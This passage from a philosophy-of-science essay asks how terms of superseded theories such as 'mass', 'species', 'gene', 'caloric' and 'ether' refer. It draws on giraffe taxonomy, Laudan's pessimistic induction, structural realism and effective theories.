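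But the momentum law was also central to Newton's mechanics, and he never had to choose between that law and the belief that mass is the same in every frame. Proper mass seems the better candidate, though not by enough to show that Field was wrong. Field also warns that our own terms may have the same problem. Physicists expect a quantum theory of gravity to replace some of the quantities in Einstein's theory, such as the Ricci tensor, which describes an aspect of the curvature of spacetime. He doubts both that "Ricci tensor" straightforwardly refers to something and that it refers to nothing.

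### The proton at 60% of the speed of light

Suppose someone who uses "mass" as Newton did asks for the mass of a proton moving at 60% of the speed of light. By Field's rule, an answer that gives only the proper mass or only the relativistic mass is neither true nor false. The answer "3 × 10⁻²⁷ kg" is false because it is wrong for both quantities, while "between 1.6 and 2.1 × 10⁻²⁷ kg" is true because both fall in that range.

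The answer "It is either 1.67 or 2.09 × 10⁻²⁷ kg" is also true by this rule, but the asker would probably conclude that the proton has only one of these masses and that the answerer doesn't know which. A better reply is that the proton has a proper mass of 1.67 × 10⁻²⁷ kg and a relativistic mass of 2.09 × 10⁻²⁷ kg. Both claims are true, and neither uses "mass" in Newton's sense. The asker would still need to know how the two differ, for example that multiplying the relativistic mass by the proton's velocity gives its momentum.

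A physics student who asks the same question today relies on physicists who use "mass" for proper mass, so "1.67 × 10⁻²⁷ kg" is simply true. It is also a true answer to the Newtonian if the proton is moving at 30 metres per second, because proper mass and relativistic mass round to the same figure at that speed.

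## What if a word has many candidate referents, as "species" does?

Relativity has two candidate referents for Newton's word "mass", but biology has far more for "species". In 1997 the biologist Richard Mayden counted at least 22 proposed definitions. Biologists have argued for most of a century about which one is right.

### Four ways to define a species

Most of the definitions develop one of four ideas:

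- **Interbreeding.** Ernst Mayr wrote in 1942 that a species is a group of natural populations that actually or potentially interbreed and that are reproductively isolated from other such groups.
- **Phylogenetic.** In Joel Cracraft's 1983 version, a species is the smallest group of organisms with a shared line of descent that biologists can tell apart from every other such group.
- **Ecological.** Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1976 that a species is a lineage with its own niche, meaning its own way of living off its surroundings.
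- **Morphological.** A species is a group of organisms that resemble each other in form more than they resemble anything else.

Lions and zebras are two species under all four definitions, but the definitions classify many other organisms differently. Bdelloid rotifers are microscopic water animals that appear to reproduce without sex, and nobody has ever found a male. Biologists have described more than 400 bdelloid species by their shape. Mayr's definition doesn't apply to them, because no two bdelloids interbreed.

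*Ensatina* salamanders live in the mountains around California's Central Valley. Neighbouring populations interbreed most of the way around this ring, but where its two ends meet in the south, the coastal and inland forms rarely or never do. By Mayr's definition they look like two species in the south and one species everywhere else. (Geneticists have since found some breaks in the ring, so the case is less tidy than textbooks suggest.)

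Bur oaks and swamp white oaks hybridise where they grow together, yet they keep their own leaf shapes and habitats. Van Valen thought that a bur oak in Quebec probably exchanges more genes with nearby swamp white oaks than with bur oaks in Texas. Mayr's definition, strictly applied, would make the two oaks one species, while the ecological definition makes them two.

The opposite problem arose with the mosquito *Anopheles maculipennis*. Doctors in Europe once wondered why some places had plenty of these mosquitoes but no malaria. The name turned out to cover several species whose adults look alike but don't interbreed, and only some of them readily bite people.

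### How much the count changes

In *The Impact of Species Concept on Biodiversity Studies* (2004), Paul-Michael Agapow and colleagues searched the literature for groups of organisms that taxonomists had classified under both a phylogenetic species concept and another concept. The phylogenetic lists had 48% more species, with smaller populations and ranges. Different people had often made the two lists at different times, so better data may explain part of the increase.

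George Barrowclough and colleagues (2016), in *How Many Kinds of Birds Are There and Why Does It Matter?*, sampled 200 of 9,159 traditional bird species and used appearance and distribution to count the distinguishable groups within each. Counting each group as a species, they estimated that the world has 18,043 bird species, with a 95% confidence interval of 15,845 to 20,470. That is about twice the traditional number, though they added no newly discovered birds. They also looked at genetic studies of 437 traditional species and found an average of 2.4 separate units in each. This average may be too high for birds in general, since geneticists tend to study species in which they already suspect hidden variety.

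### Counting giraffes

Until its 2025 report, IUCN recognised a single giraffe species as an interim consensus, pending a reassessment of the evidence. IUCN then recognised four species, and still did in late September 2026, according to Mongabay's *In war-torn South Sudan, giraffes retain a surprisingly healthy gene pool* (2026).

Much of the case for four giraffe species is that the groups rarely exchange genes. Winter, Fennessy and Janke (2018), in *Limited introgression supports division of giraffe into four species*, compared 21 stretches of DNA from 137 giraffes and estimated that fewer than one migrant per generation moved between the groups. A common rule of thumb is that about one migrant per generation is enough to stop two populations from drifting far apart genetically.

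Kenya is a good test case because Nubian, reticulated and Masai giraffes have adjoining ranges there. Coimbra, Winter, Muneza and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic analysis reveals limited hybridization among three giraffe species in Kenya*, analysed the genomes of 128 wild giraffes. Thirteen reticulated giraffes had some Nubian ancestry, probably from interbreeding long ago, but the team found no statistically significant gene flow today.

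In a University of Copenhagen announcement (2024), other geneticists declined to settle the number of species and stressed that even the most different lineages had exchanged genes "pretty freely" when conditions were right. Both teams accept that giraffes interbred in the past, but Mayr's phrase "actually or potentially interbreed" doesn't specify how much weight that should have, or whether it matters that giraffes still hybridise in zoos. The Giraffe Conservation Foundation's *4 giraffe species recognized in historic IUCN decision* compares the differences between giraffes to those between brown bears and polar bears. That comparison doesn't settle the question either, because those bears sometimes mate in the wild and have fertile cubs.

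The number of species counted depends on the method of analysis as well as the definition. Petzold and Hassanin (2020), in *A comparative approach for species delimitation based on multiple methods*, applied many statistical methods to the available giraffe DNA and got anything from two to six species. They warned that one family of methods tends to split species too finely.

IUCN's task force used a Traffic Light System instead of a single definition of species. IUCN describes the system as grading each group's distinctiveness by physical traits, genetic divergence and geography. Kargopoulos, Marugán-Lobón, Chinsamy and colleagues (2024), in *Heads up*, likewise argue for four species because skull shape, DNA and mating in the wild all support that number. When different kinds of evidence agree, the result depends less on which definition someone prefers, but someone still has to decide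 how distinct a group must be to count as a species.

### Is there one right definition?

Monists think "species" has a single referent, and Kevin de Queiroz gives perhaps the best defence of this view. He argues that nearly all the definitions describe a lineage of populations that evolves separately from others, and that they differ only over which sign of separation to look for. When a lineage splits, the two halves may come to look different, stop interbreeding and occupy different niches, but these changes take time and don't always happen in the same order. This explains why the definitions agree about lions and zebras, which separated long ago, and disagree about recent splits. However, it doesn't settle how many species of giraffe there are, because giraffe lineages split recently. It also works poorly for asexual organisms, since every clone of a bdelloid rotifer evolves separately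 from the others.

Pluralists think several definitions of "species" are correct. Kitcher argued in 1984 that biologists ask different kinds of question, some about what organisms have in common now and some about their ancestry, and that each kind may require its own way of grouping them. Critics worry that this would allow any grouping at all. Kitcher responded by admitting only groupings that serve real biological research. John Dupré, who calls his view "promiscuous realism", also admits groupings that serve other purposes. Botanists long put onions and garlic in the lily family, but Dupré sees no reason why a cook or a gardener should call them lilies.

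Marc Ereshefsky went further in his 1992 paper *Eliminative Pluralism*. He argued that if interbreeding, ancestry and ecology produce different kinds of lineage, there is no single category of species, and biologists should replace the word with "biospecies", "phylospecies" and "ecospecies". This would prevent some confusion, but so would saying "species in Mayr's sense". In 2010 he accepted that there are practical reasons to keep the word, but he still doubted that it names a single category.

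Michael Ghiselin and David Hull argued that each species is an individual, more like a family or a nation than like gold. On their view, a giraffe is part of its species as a citizen is part of a nation, and "reticulated giraffe" works like a proper name. If the reticulated giraffe died out and an identical animal later evolved from other ancestors, it would belong to a new species. Kitcher objected, using the example of an all-female whiptail lizard that arose when two other species hybridised. If it died out and the same cross produced matching lizards again, he thought biologists could sensibly say that the species had returned. Whoever is right, we can't work out how many giraffe species there are just from the view that species are individuals. We also need to know what makes one species separate from another, just as we would for nations if we wanted to count them.

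### Does "species" refer to nothing, or to many things?

Several categories fit much of what biologists believe about species, so pluralism doesn't make "species" like "demon". But under Lewis's 1970 rule, a theoretical term refers to nothing if several things fit it. Then it wouldn't be true that giraffes and okapis are different species, even though every definition in use separates them.

Field's idea of partial reference gives better results. "Giraffes and okapis are different species" is true because it comes out true under every acceptable definition of "species". "There are exactly four species of giraffe" is neither true nor false if acceptable definitions give different numbers.

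But a biologist, unlike Newton, can say which candidate she means. Barrowclough and colleagues stated their definition when they estimated that there are 18,043 species of birds, so "species" in their estimate refers to groups that fit that definition. In Kitcher's terms, the word's reference potential includes several definitions, and context can select one. It seems best to combine the two accounts and say that "species" refers to one category when the speaker, or an expert she relies on, has settled on a definition, and partially refers to several when nobody has.

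### A second case, "gene"

Philosophers often say that early geneticists thought of the gene as three things: the unit of function, which helps to produce some trait; the unit of recombination, which chromosomes exchange whole or not at all; and the unit of mutation, the smallest piece that can change. In the 1950s Seymour Benzer showed that these units differ in size, and he named them the cistron, the recon and the muton. The cistron is usually much larger than the other two.

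Benzer used the cis-trans test to identify cistrons. Kitcher explains the test with an organism that has two copies of a chromosome and two mutations. If both mutations are on the same copy, the other copy is intact and the organism is normal. If the mutations are on different copies and damage the same functional unit, neither copy of that unit works and the organism is abnormal. If they are on different copies but damage different units, each copy supplies what the other lacks and the organism is normal. So two mutations belong to the same cistron if the organism is normal when they are on the same copy but abnormal when they are on different copies.

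By 1961 Benzer had found two cistrons, or units of function, and about 300 sites of mutation in a short region of the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria. The question "How many genes does this region contain?" therefore seems to have the answer "two" if a gene is a cistron and "hundreds" if it is a muton, the smallest unit that can mutate. But as Kitcher points out, few early geneticists thought that a mutation changes a whole gene, so the muton was never a strong candidate for what "gene" referred to.

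The recon, a segment within which recombination can't occur, was a better candidate for what "gene" referred to. In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant concluded that white eyes and eosin (pinkish) eyes in fruit flies came from two versions of one gene, because his experiments showed no recombination between them. A larger sample of flies would probably have shown some. Kitcher thinks Sturtevant meant a recon by "gene", so Sturtevant's claim was false. When later geneticists cited the same flies as an example of one gene with several versions, they meant a segment that covered both sites, and what they said could be true.

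Even the unit of function has no single size. Some mutations are "leaky", meaning the altered protein still partly works. Two leaky mutations in the DNA for one protein can leave the organism looking normal even when they are on opposite copies. The test then counts two cistrons where a biochemist would count one gene. Kitcher concludes that biologists can let "gene" mean different things in different specialties, as long as they can fall back on a molecular description when the word might cause confusion. He notes that they now tend to ask how the genetic material replicates, not how genes do, and that question doesn't depend on how anyone divides the material into genes.

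### What to tell the person who asked

Each position leads to a different reply to "How many species of giraffe are there?"

| Position | Reply |
|---|---|
| Monism, with Mayr's definition | Four, if very little interbreeding in the wild is isolation enough; fewer, if the ability to interbreed counts |
| Monism, with Cracraft's definition | Up to eight, if biologists can tell all of IUCN's subspecies apart |
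| Kitcher's pluralism | It depends on what the biologist is trying to explain |
| Dupré's pluralism | It depends on the purpose, which need not be scientific |
| Ereshefsky's eliminativism | Ask about biospecies or phylospecies instead |
| Species as individuals | As many as there are separate lineages, however we decide what counts as separate |

(The figure of eight comes from IUCN's seven subspecies plus the reticulated giraffe, which has none.)

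Most people who ask rely on zoologists to know what "species" means, so a good answer to give them is "four, according to IUCN, though some zoologists count differently."

The number of giraffe species recognized affects which animals look safe to conservationists. TRT World's *Africa’s giraffes aren’t all the same* gives the Giraffe Conservation Foundation's estimates of about 69,000 southern giraffes, 44,000 Masai, 21,000 reticulated and 7,000 northern. Counted as one species, they total 141,000, of which northern giraffes make up 5%. IFAW's *How new science is changing giraffe conservation* argues that healthy southern herds hid steep declines elsewhere for decades.

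An American lawyer needs yet another count, because the US Endangered Species Act lets the government list a subspecies as a "species". The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Listing the Giraffe* (2024) proposed seven separate listings: the three northern subspecies, the two southern ones, the reticulated giraffe and the Masai giraffe. The agency didn't think the southern subspecies were in enough danger to qualify, but it proposed to protect them anyway because they look so much like the others. It also asked the public whether it should list giraffes by species or by subspecies. So the answer "four" would be true by IUCN's standard but could mislead the lawyer about which animals the proposal covers.

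Someone interested in evolutionary history needs more than a species count. Africa Geographic reports that the main giraffe lineages separated roughly 230,000 to 370,000 years ago and that northern and southern giraffes later interbred. The Conversation's *How many giraffe species are there* describes the reticulated giraffe as arguably a hybrid lineage and the family's history as a network rather than a tree. An answerer can say which populations split, when, and which later exchanged genes without deciding which are species.

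## Does a theory's success show that its terms refer, and what survives if they do not?

The verdicts on phlogiston, mass and species all depend on today's science. We say that "phlogiston" refers to nothing because modern chemistry has no such substance. But a chemist in 1780 could have used phlogiston theory in the same way to conclude that an older word referred to nothing. If later theories replace ours, someone who corrects a questioner's vocabulary may be replacing one word that refers to nothing with another.

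People usually trust today's theories because they work. Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least roughly true, even about things nobody can observe, and that their central terms refer. Putnam argued in 1975 that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle.

### Two arguments from history

Putnam also saw a threat to this view that he thought realists had to block. In 1978 he imagined someone reasoning that no theoretical term in the science of fifty or more years ago referred to anything, so none of today's will turn out to refer either. Philosophers call this argument the pessimistic induction, or pessimistic meta-induction. Under Putnam's principle of the benefit of the doubt, Bohr's "electron" and Mendel's "gene" do refer, so the argument's premise is false.

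In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), the philosopher Larry Laudan questioned whether a theory's success is evidence that its terms refer. He argued that a theory can succeed even if its terms don't refer, and can fail even if they do.

Theories often do badly even when their terms refer. Atoms exist, but eighteenth-century atomic theories were so unsuccessful that most chemists gave them up. Alfred Wegener was right that the continents move, but his theory failed for about thirty years, until geologists had heavily modified it. A theory can be right that something exists and wrong about nearly everything that thing does, so reference is not sufficient for success.

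Reference is not necessary for success either. Laudan listed twelve theories that he considered successful in their day, although their central terms, as far as we can now tell, referred to nothing. They included the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, the effluvia that supposedly caused static electricity, the universal flood of early geology, phlogiston, caloric, the vibratory theory of heat and the vital forces of physiology. The others were circular inertia, spontaneous generation, and two kinds of ether, one for light and one for electromagnetism.

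The optical ether is his strongest example. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that this medium filled space and carried light as air carries sound. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light, which relied on the ether, implied that a bright spot would appear at the center of a disc's shadow. Hardly anyone expected the spot, but experiment confirmed it.

Laudan guessed, without counting, that for every successful theory whose terms refer, one could find half a dozen successful ones whose terms mostly don't. He concluded that the success of today's theories doesn't entitle us to say that their terms refer, not that those terms refer to nothing. A realist could claim only that *some* of a successful theory's central terms refer. Laudan replied that realists would then lose their reason for expecting new theories to keep the referents of old ones, since nobody would know which terms had referred.

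### Which theories should count?

Fitting the facts is too easy a standard for success, because anyone can build known facts into a theory. Psillos (1999), in *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, therefore requires a successful theory to make novel predictions. A prediction can count as novel even if people already knew the fact, as they knew about the tides before Newton, provided the theorist didn't use it to construct the theory. Psillos also excludes immature sciences, meaning those that lacked a settled body of background beliefs. He thinks the study of heat matured once physicists had accepted Newton's mechanics, the impossibility of perpetual motion and the principle that heat flows only from warm bodies to cold ones.

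These tests shorten Laudan's list. The theory of crystalline spheres probably made no novel predictions, and the theories of humours and effluvia belonged to immature sciences. But Laudan had pointed out that some realists define a mature science as one whose theories preserve their predecessors, which makes their claim about mature sciences true by definition. He added that physics was surely mature when it relied on the ether. Psillos accepts that the theories of caloric and the optical ether pass both tests, so he still has to explain those two cases.

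Peter Lewis objected in 2001 that arguments from lists of successful theories whose terms failed to refer commit a base-rate fallacy. Suppose that in some past century only 100 of 1,000 theories had terms that referred, and that 90% of those theories succeeded, against 10% of the rest. Then 90 successful theories had terms that referred and 90 did not, even though success was a good sign of reference. If 500 of 1,000 theories have terms that refer today, the same percentages give 450 successful theories whose terms refer and 50 whose terms don't. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender added in 2004 that Putnam's miracle argument has the same problem, because nobody knows what proportion of today's theories have terms that refer.

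Realists can argue that the proportion of successful theories whose terms refer has risen. Ludwig Fahrbach has estimated that about four-fifths of all scientific work dates from after 1950, and nearly every theory on Laudan's list is much older. The terms of theories that have survived so much extra testing may well be more likely to refer. But science was already growing fast in 1890, and physicists then could have made the same argument for the ether.

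The philosopher Kyle Stanford shifted the argument from theories to the people who think of them. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out every alternative they can think of, but this works only if the true theory is among those they considered. In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, Stanford argued that it often hasn't been. Later scientists repeatedly accepted a theory that the earlier evidence had supported just as well, but that nobody at the time had conceived of.

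A scientist can be confident that a theory has no alternative and still be wrong, as August Weismann was. *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (Stanford 2003) recounts his 1892 argument that an embryo must divide up its hereditary material as it grows, so that each kind of cell gets only the part it needs. He thought that cells with identical hereditary material could not differ. In fact nearly every cell in the body carries the same DNA, and different kinds of cell use different parts of it.

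Better instruments don't remove this problem, because scientists can still fail to imagine the right theory. A larger and more varied scientific community might help, and so might an AI that could work through theories no human has considered. The problem is worst for words like "ether", which physicists used because they couldn't think of an alternative. It matters less for "oxygen" and "electron", since people can collect oxygen and steer electrons in many independent ways. Dark energy, which cosmologists posit to explain why the universe is expanding ever faster, seems more likely than the electron to be abandoned as the ether was.

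### Caloric and the speed of sound

*A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat* (Votsis and Schurz, 2012) describes Lavoisier's version of the caloric theory, in which particles of caloric repelled each other but attracted ordinary matter, and the total amount of caloric never changed. The theory explained why things expand when heated, since the added caloric pushed their particles apart. It also helped to explain Joseph Black's discovery that melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer. Black held that the caloric combined with the water and became latent, so that a thermometer no longer registered it, and that it came back out when the water froze.

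Pierre-Simon Laplace, who accepted this theory, used it to correct an error of Newton's about sound. The speed of sound in a gas depends on how steeply its pressure P rises as its density ρ rises:

speed = √(dP/dρ)

Newton had in effect assumed that air stays at the same temperature while a sound wave squeezes it. Pressure is then proportional to density, and the formula for the speed of sound becomes √(P/ρ). For air at 0 °C this gives about 280 metres per second, but the measured speed is about 331.

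Laplace realised that a sound wave squeezes the air too quickly for heat to escape. In his terms, the compression turns latent caloric into caloric that a thermometer can register. This warms the air, which then pushes back harder. Pressure now rises in proportion to ρ^γ, and the formula becomes:

speed = √(γP/ρ)

Here γ is the heat needed to warm some air by one degree at constant pressure, divided by the heat needed to do so at constant volume. It is about 1.40, so the speed is 280 × √1.40, or about 331 metres per second. The values of γ available to Laplace were less accurate. Physicists could measure γ in experiments on heat, without using the speed of sound, so Laplace had not simply adjusted his theory to fit the measured speed.

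Psillos argues that this success depended on the claim that sound travels adiabatically, meaning that no heat enters or leaves the air during each compression, and not on heat being a fluid. Physicists still accept the adiabatic claim. He generalises the point into a position often called selective realism, on which a hypothesis earns credit for a prediction only if the rest of the theory can't yield the prediction without it and no other well-motivated hypothesis could replace it. Psillos thinks that the parts of old theories that earned credit have mostly survived, and that the parts scientists discarded did not contribute to the theories' success. A theory can therefore be approximately true even if one of its central terms refers to nothing, which Laudan had denied.

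Laplace's mathematics partly supports this. He assumed that a body of gas holds a definite amount of heat, determined by its pressure and density, as it would if heat were a stored fluid. That assumption is false, but the formula for the speed of sound requires only the weaker claim that no heat enters or leaves the gas during the compression.

Hasok Chang argued in 2003 that too little of the caloric theory survived to help the realist. As Votsis and Schurz report his view, modern physics kept only what the theory said about observable phenomena, which opponents of realism never doubted. For example, air does get warmer when compressed quickly, but not because it releases latent caloric. And some of the theory's best explanations, such as that of expansion, relied on caloric being a fluid whose particles repel each other.

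Stanford objects that we can easily identify the idle parts of the caloric theory now because we know which parts physicists dropped. Psillos replies that scientists could tell at the time, and that Lavoisier and Laplace treated caloric as speculative. But Stanford quotes Lavoisier writing that it is difficult to conceive of these phenomena without "a real, material substance" that pushes the molecules of bodies apart. If Lavoisier and Weismann misjudged which parts of their theories were indispensable, we may be misjudging ours. Stanford calls such defences of realism Pyrrhic victories, because they rescue part of an old theory without showing which part of the current one to trust.

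An answerer that holds the successor theory can tell in hindsight which of Laplace's claims were responsible for his theory's success, even if it can't do this for its own theory.

### Was caloric heat or entropy?

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot compared a steam engine to a water mill. He thought caloric drives the engine by falling from a hot body to a cold one, and that all of it comes out at the bottom, as water does from a mill.

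Take an ideal reversible engine, which could run backwards and return everything to its starting state. It takes in 1,000 J of heat from a boiler at 500 K (227 °C) and gives out 600 J to a condenser at 300 K (27 °C). The other 400 J become work, so heat does not pass through the engine unchanged. But now divide each amount of heat by the temperature at which it enters or leaves:

1,000 J ÷ 500 K = 2 J/K

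600 J ÷ 300 K = 2 J/K

In a reversible engine, the entropy that enters equals the entropy that leaves, so entropy behaves as Carnot thought caloric did. The physicist Hugh Callendar identified Carnot's caloric with entropy in 1911.

Suppose instead that the 1,000 J flow from the boiler to the condenser through a metal bar, without driving anything. All 1,000 J arrive, so this time the amount of heat stays the same. The amount of entropy increases, because the boiler loses 2 J/K while the condenser gains 1,000 ÷ 300, or about 3.3 J/K.

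| Belief about caloric | True of heat? | True of entropy? |
|---|---|---|
| The amount that leaves a hot body reaches the cold body touching it | Yes | No |
| The amount that enters an ideal engine comes out again | No | Yes |
| A body contains a definite amount of it | No | Yes |
| It is a fluid made of particles | No | No |

(Heat fails the third line because physicists now use "heat" for energy on its way from one body to another, not for something a body stores.)

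Caloric therefore resembles phlogiston in that no substance fits its description, and mass in that two quantities each have some of the properties attributed to it. If being a fluid was essential to the meaning of "caloric", the word referred to nothing. If it wasn't, Field's idea of partial reference fits well, and Carnot's claim that an ideal engine gives out all the caloric it takes in is neither true nor false.

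For the question about the stove and the pot, heat is a better candidate than entropy. Warming a litre of water from 20 °C to 100 °C takes about 335,000 J. Someone asking in 1800 would not have heard of joules, but Lavoisier and Laplace measured heat by the amount of ice it melts, and 335,000 J melts about a kilogram of ice. Entropy gives no single answer, because a hot plate at 500 K would lose about 670 J/K while the water gained about 1,010 J/K.

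### Fresnel's equations without the ether

Laudan's other hard case led the philosopher John Worrall to revive structural realism in 1989. He agreed with Laudan that scientific revolutions change what scientists think the world is made of, but he thought the equations of successful theories tend to survive because they get the relations between things right.

Worrall's main example is the set of equations that Fresnel found for light striking a surface such as glass. Let *i* be the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, and *r* the matching angle for the ray inside the glass. Amplitude measures how strongly the light vibrates. For light that vibrates parallel to the surface, ignoring a sign, one of the equations is:

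reflected amplitude ÷ incoming amplitude = sin(*i* − *r*) ÷ sin(*i* + *r*)

If light hits ordinary glass at 45°, *r* is about 28° and the ratio is about 0.30. The energy depends on the square of the amplitude, so the glass reflects about 9% of it. Fresnel thought that the amplitude described the motion of ether molecules. Following James Clerk Maxwell's theory, physicists now take it to be the strength of an oscillating electric field, but they use the same equation and get the same 9%.

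Some realists go further than Worrall and hold that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field. Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg suggested this in 1982 because the field plays the causal role that physicists had given to the ether. Psillos agrees because he thinks the core description of the ether required only a structure that carries light waves. But Maxwell insisted that energy passing from one body to another must be in some material substance on the way. Stanford concludes that Maxwell was wrong about what belonged in the core description of his own term, and that we could easily be wrong about ours.

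Stanford also doubts that we can tell which claims are about structure. Weismann's claim that different cells receive different hereditary material sounds like a claim about structure, and it was false. Even an equation that survives may no longer describe anything basic. Francis Galton's law of inheritance held that each parent contributes a quarter of a person's hereditary makeup, each grandparent a sixteenth, and so on. Geneticists can still use the law to predict averages in some populations, but they no longer think inheritance works by these fractions.

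Votsis and Schurz tested structural realism on the caloric theory. In Lavoisier's account, heating a body adds caloric, which strengthens the repulsion inside it and makes it expand. In the modern account, heating adds kinetic energy, which raises the pressure inside the body and makes it expand. Votsis and Schurz conclude that the two explanations have the same structure even though caloric doesn't exist. This is correct, but the shared structure is only that heating a body increases something inside it, which increases some outward push. Most explanations of expansion would have that form.

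### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general version of this worry in 1928, when he criticised Russell for arguing that we know only the structure of the unobserved world.

Suppose a theory claims only that there are four hidden particles and some relation that links them in a ring, from the first to the second, third and fourth and back to the first. We can find such a relation among a cup, a key, a pen and a coin by writing down the pairs cup–key, key–pen, pen–coin and coin–cup. The relation "comes just before, in one of these pairs" links the four objects in a ring. We could do this with any four things, so the claim about structure implies only that there are at least four. In general, the bare claim that some relation with a given structure exists implies nothing except how many things there are.

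The Ramsey sentence of a theory is less bare, because it keeps the words for what people can observe. Worrall came to identify a theory's structure with its Ramsey sentence. But William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman argued in 1985 that the objection still applies. If everything the theory implies about observable things is true, and the world contains enough other things, then some set of relations will make the Ramsey sentence true. Someone who believes the Ramsey sentence therefore believes little more than someone who believes only what the theory implies about observable things.

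One reply is that structural realists mean real relations, such as attracting or causing, not arbitrary lists of pairs. This rules out the cup and the key, but anyone who knows which relations are real knows more than structure. Another reply is that scientists don't work with bare structure. Fresnel's equation relates angles to the brightness of light, both of which people can measure, and it applies to pieces of glass that nobody has tested. This seems right, but it defends the equation mainly as a way to predict measurements, and opponents of realism also accept that the equation does this.

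### When an old term must have a counterpart

In *Preservation of Empirical Success and Intertheoretical Correspondence*, Gerhard Schurz tries to show that more than an old theory's predictions must survive in its successor. He proved a theorem about cases where the successor keeps the old theory's successes, however different the two ontologies are.

Suppose the old theory ascribes a hidden property F to some objects, and that F shows up in at least two different tests:

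- If x undergoes test 1, then x has F if and only if x gives result 1.
- If x undergoes test 2, then x has F if and only if x gives result 2.

Anyone who has seen an object give result 1 can now predict that it will give result 2, even if nobody has ever put it through test 2. Suppose the new theory makes the same predictions, and does so by means of its own hidden properties instead of merely listing the results. Suppose also that the two theories share their words for the tests and results, and that neither implies which tests people will decide to carry out. Then the new theory must contain some expression G for which this holds:

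- If x undergoes either test, then x has F if and only if x has G.

Schurz says that F refers indirectly to whatever G describes. The theorem doesn't cover theories that invent a new cause for each event. If a demon caused Monday's seizure on a whim, nothing follows about Tuesday, so a successor theory has no prediction to preserve.

Schurz finds no counterpart for the word "phlogiston" by itself, but he matches "rich in phlogiston" with "electropositive", which means roughly that a substance's atoms readily give up electrons. He thinks chemists were right about the outer structure of this property (how it shows up in tests) but wrong about its inner structure, which they took to be the presence of a special substance. He also matches the amount of caloric in a body with the average kinetic energy of its molecules. This can't be right for latent caloric, because melting ice absorbs heat while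 the average kinetic energy of its molecules stays the same.

A new theory may contain several counterparts of an old term that agree in all the old tests but differ elsewhere. In *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth*, Schurz (2011) applies the theorem to Newton's "mass", whose two counterparts are almost exactly equal at low speeds.

The theorem supports realism only if the successor theory is at least partly true. To apply the theorem to today's theories, Schurz must assume that an approximately true theory is possible in a language humans could use, although he allows that such a theory may be too complex for any human to understand. "Refers indirectly" also seems too strong. On the earth's surface, one object has more mass than another if and only if it weighs more, but "mass" doesn't refer to weight.

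G doesn't have to be a natural or simple expression either. It might be a long list of conditions joined by "or". So an AI with a much better theory than ours might have a counterpart for an asker's word and still be unable to state it in a sentence the asker could follow.

### What is left of the question

If only structure survives, an AI can still answer many questions about how one thing depends on another. Suppose a follower of Fresnel asks how strongly the ether vibrates in light reflected from glass at 45°, compared with the incoming light. For light vibrating parallel to the surface, the ratio is 0.30. The AI can give him this figure and add that what vibrates is an electric field. But if he asks how dense the ether is, the AI has no figure to give because, as Laudan observed, a theory can't assign properties to something whose existence it denies.

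Questions about caloric divide in a similar way. Someone may ask whether two litres of water need twice as much caloric as one litre to reach the same temperature, or whether the caloric that melted some ice will come out again when the water freezes. The answer to both is yes if we read the questions as being about heat. If the person asks how large the particles of caloric are, or how they fit between the particles of iron, we can only say that there are no such particles and explain what happens instead.

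A "how much" question may need more than one answer. Suppose a follower of Carnot asks how much of the caloric that enters his ideal engine leaves at the condenser. If the boiler is at 500 K and the condenser is at 300 K, the answer is 60% for heat and 100% for entropy. He needs the first figure to calculate how much ice the engine's waste heat could melt, and the second to understand why Carnot's comparison with a water mill worked as well as it did.

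## When can one still answer truly in the terms of a superseded theory?

Galileo held that falling bodies all gain speed at the same constant rate if the air doesn't slow them. Newton's theory of gravity replaced his, and Einstein's replaced Newton's. Teachers still tell students that the rate is 9.8 metres per second every second, and students who use this figure get the right answers. An AI that accepts a later theory can often give such figures if it knows how inaccurate they are under different conditions.

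### Galileo's constant and Newton's law

In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with distance from the centre of the Earth. Let g be the acceleration of a falling body at the ground and R the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. At height h, the acceleration is:

g(h) = g × R²/(R + h)²

When h is much smaller than R, we can write this as a series:

g(h) = g × (1 − 2h/R + 3h²/R² − …)

Galileo's law keeps only the first term, 1. The largest term it leaves out is 2h/R, so its error is roughly twice the height divided by the Earth's radius. At 100 metres, that is about 0.003%. At 400 km, roughly the height of the International Space Station, gravitational acceleration is about 11.5% lower than at the ground, 8.7 m/s² instead of 9.8 m/s². The estimate 2h/R is less accurate at that height, giving 12.6%, but including the next term brings it to 11.4%.

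Latitude is also a source of error. Because the Earth spins and bulges, g is about 0.5% greater at the poles than at the equator. That difference is more than a hundred times the change in g from the bottom to the top of a 100-metre tower.

### What makes a theory effective?

Physicists call a theory effective if they know that it is accurate only within some range of distances, speeds or energies, and can estimate its error inside that range. The range is the theory's domain of validity. Rivat (2020), in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, adds a stricter condition, that the limit must appear in the theory's equations and not just in a warning printed beside them. He turns Newton's law into an effective theory by adding every correction that the law's symmetries allow:

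acceleration = −(GM/r²) × (1 + a₁(r₀/r) + a₂(r₀/r)² + …)

Here G is Newton's gravitational constant, r is the distance from a body of mass M, the a's are unknown numbers, and r₀ is some short distance. When r is much larger than r₀, each correction is much smaller than the one before, but when r is close to r₀, the corrections are all about equally important. Physicists would then have to measure infinitely many a's before they could predict anything, so the theory fails there.

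One can estimate where a theory fails without knowing its successor. Suppose a follower of Galileo who has never heard of Newton adds corrections to Galileo's law in powers of h/h₀. He measures g from a balloon and finds that it falls by 0.031% for each kilometre. If he assumes that the coefficient of the first correction is about 1, as physicists usually do, he gets an h₀ of about 3,200 km. The coefficient is actually 2, so the true scale, the Earth's radius, is twice as large. He would still know roughly where his law fails long before anyone could go there.

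For Newton's law, general relativity later gave r₀ the value 2GM/c², which is about 9 mm for the Earth and 3 km for the Sun. So r₀/r is about one part in a billion at the Earth's surface and about 5 parts in 100 million at Mercury's distance from the Sun. But small errors can build up. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, a discrepancy astronomers noticed in the nineteenth century. Newton's theory is therefore accurate enough to predict where Mercury will be next week, but not how far its orbit will turn in a century.

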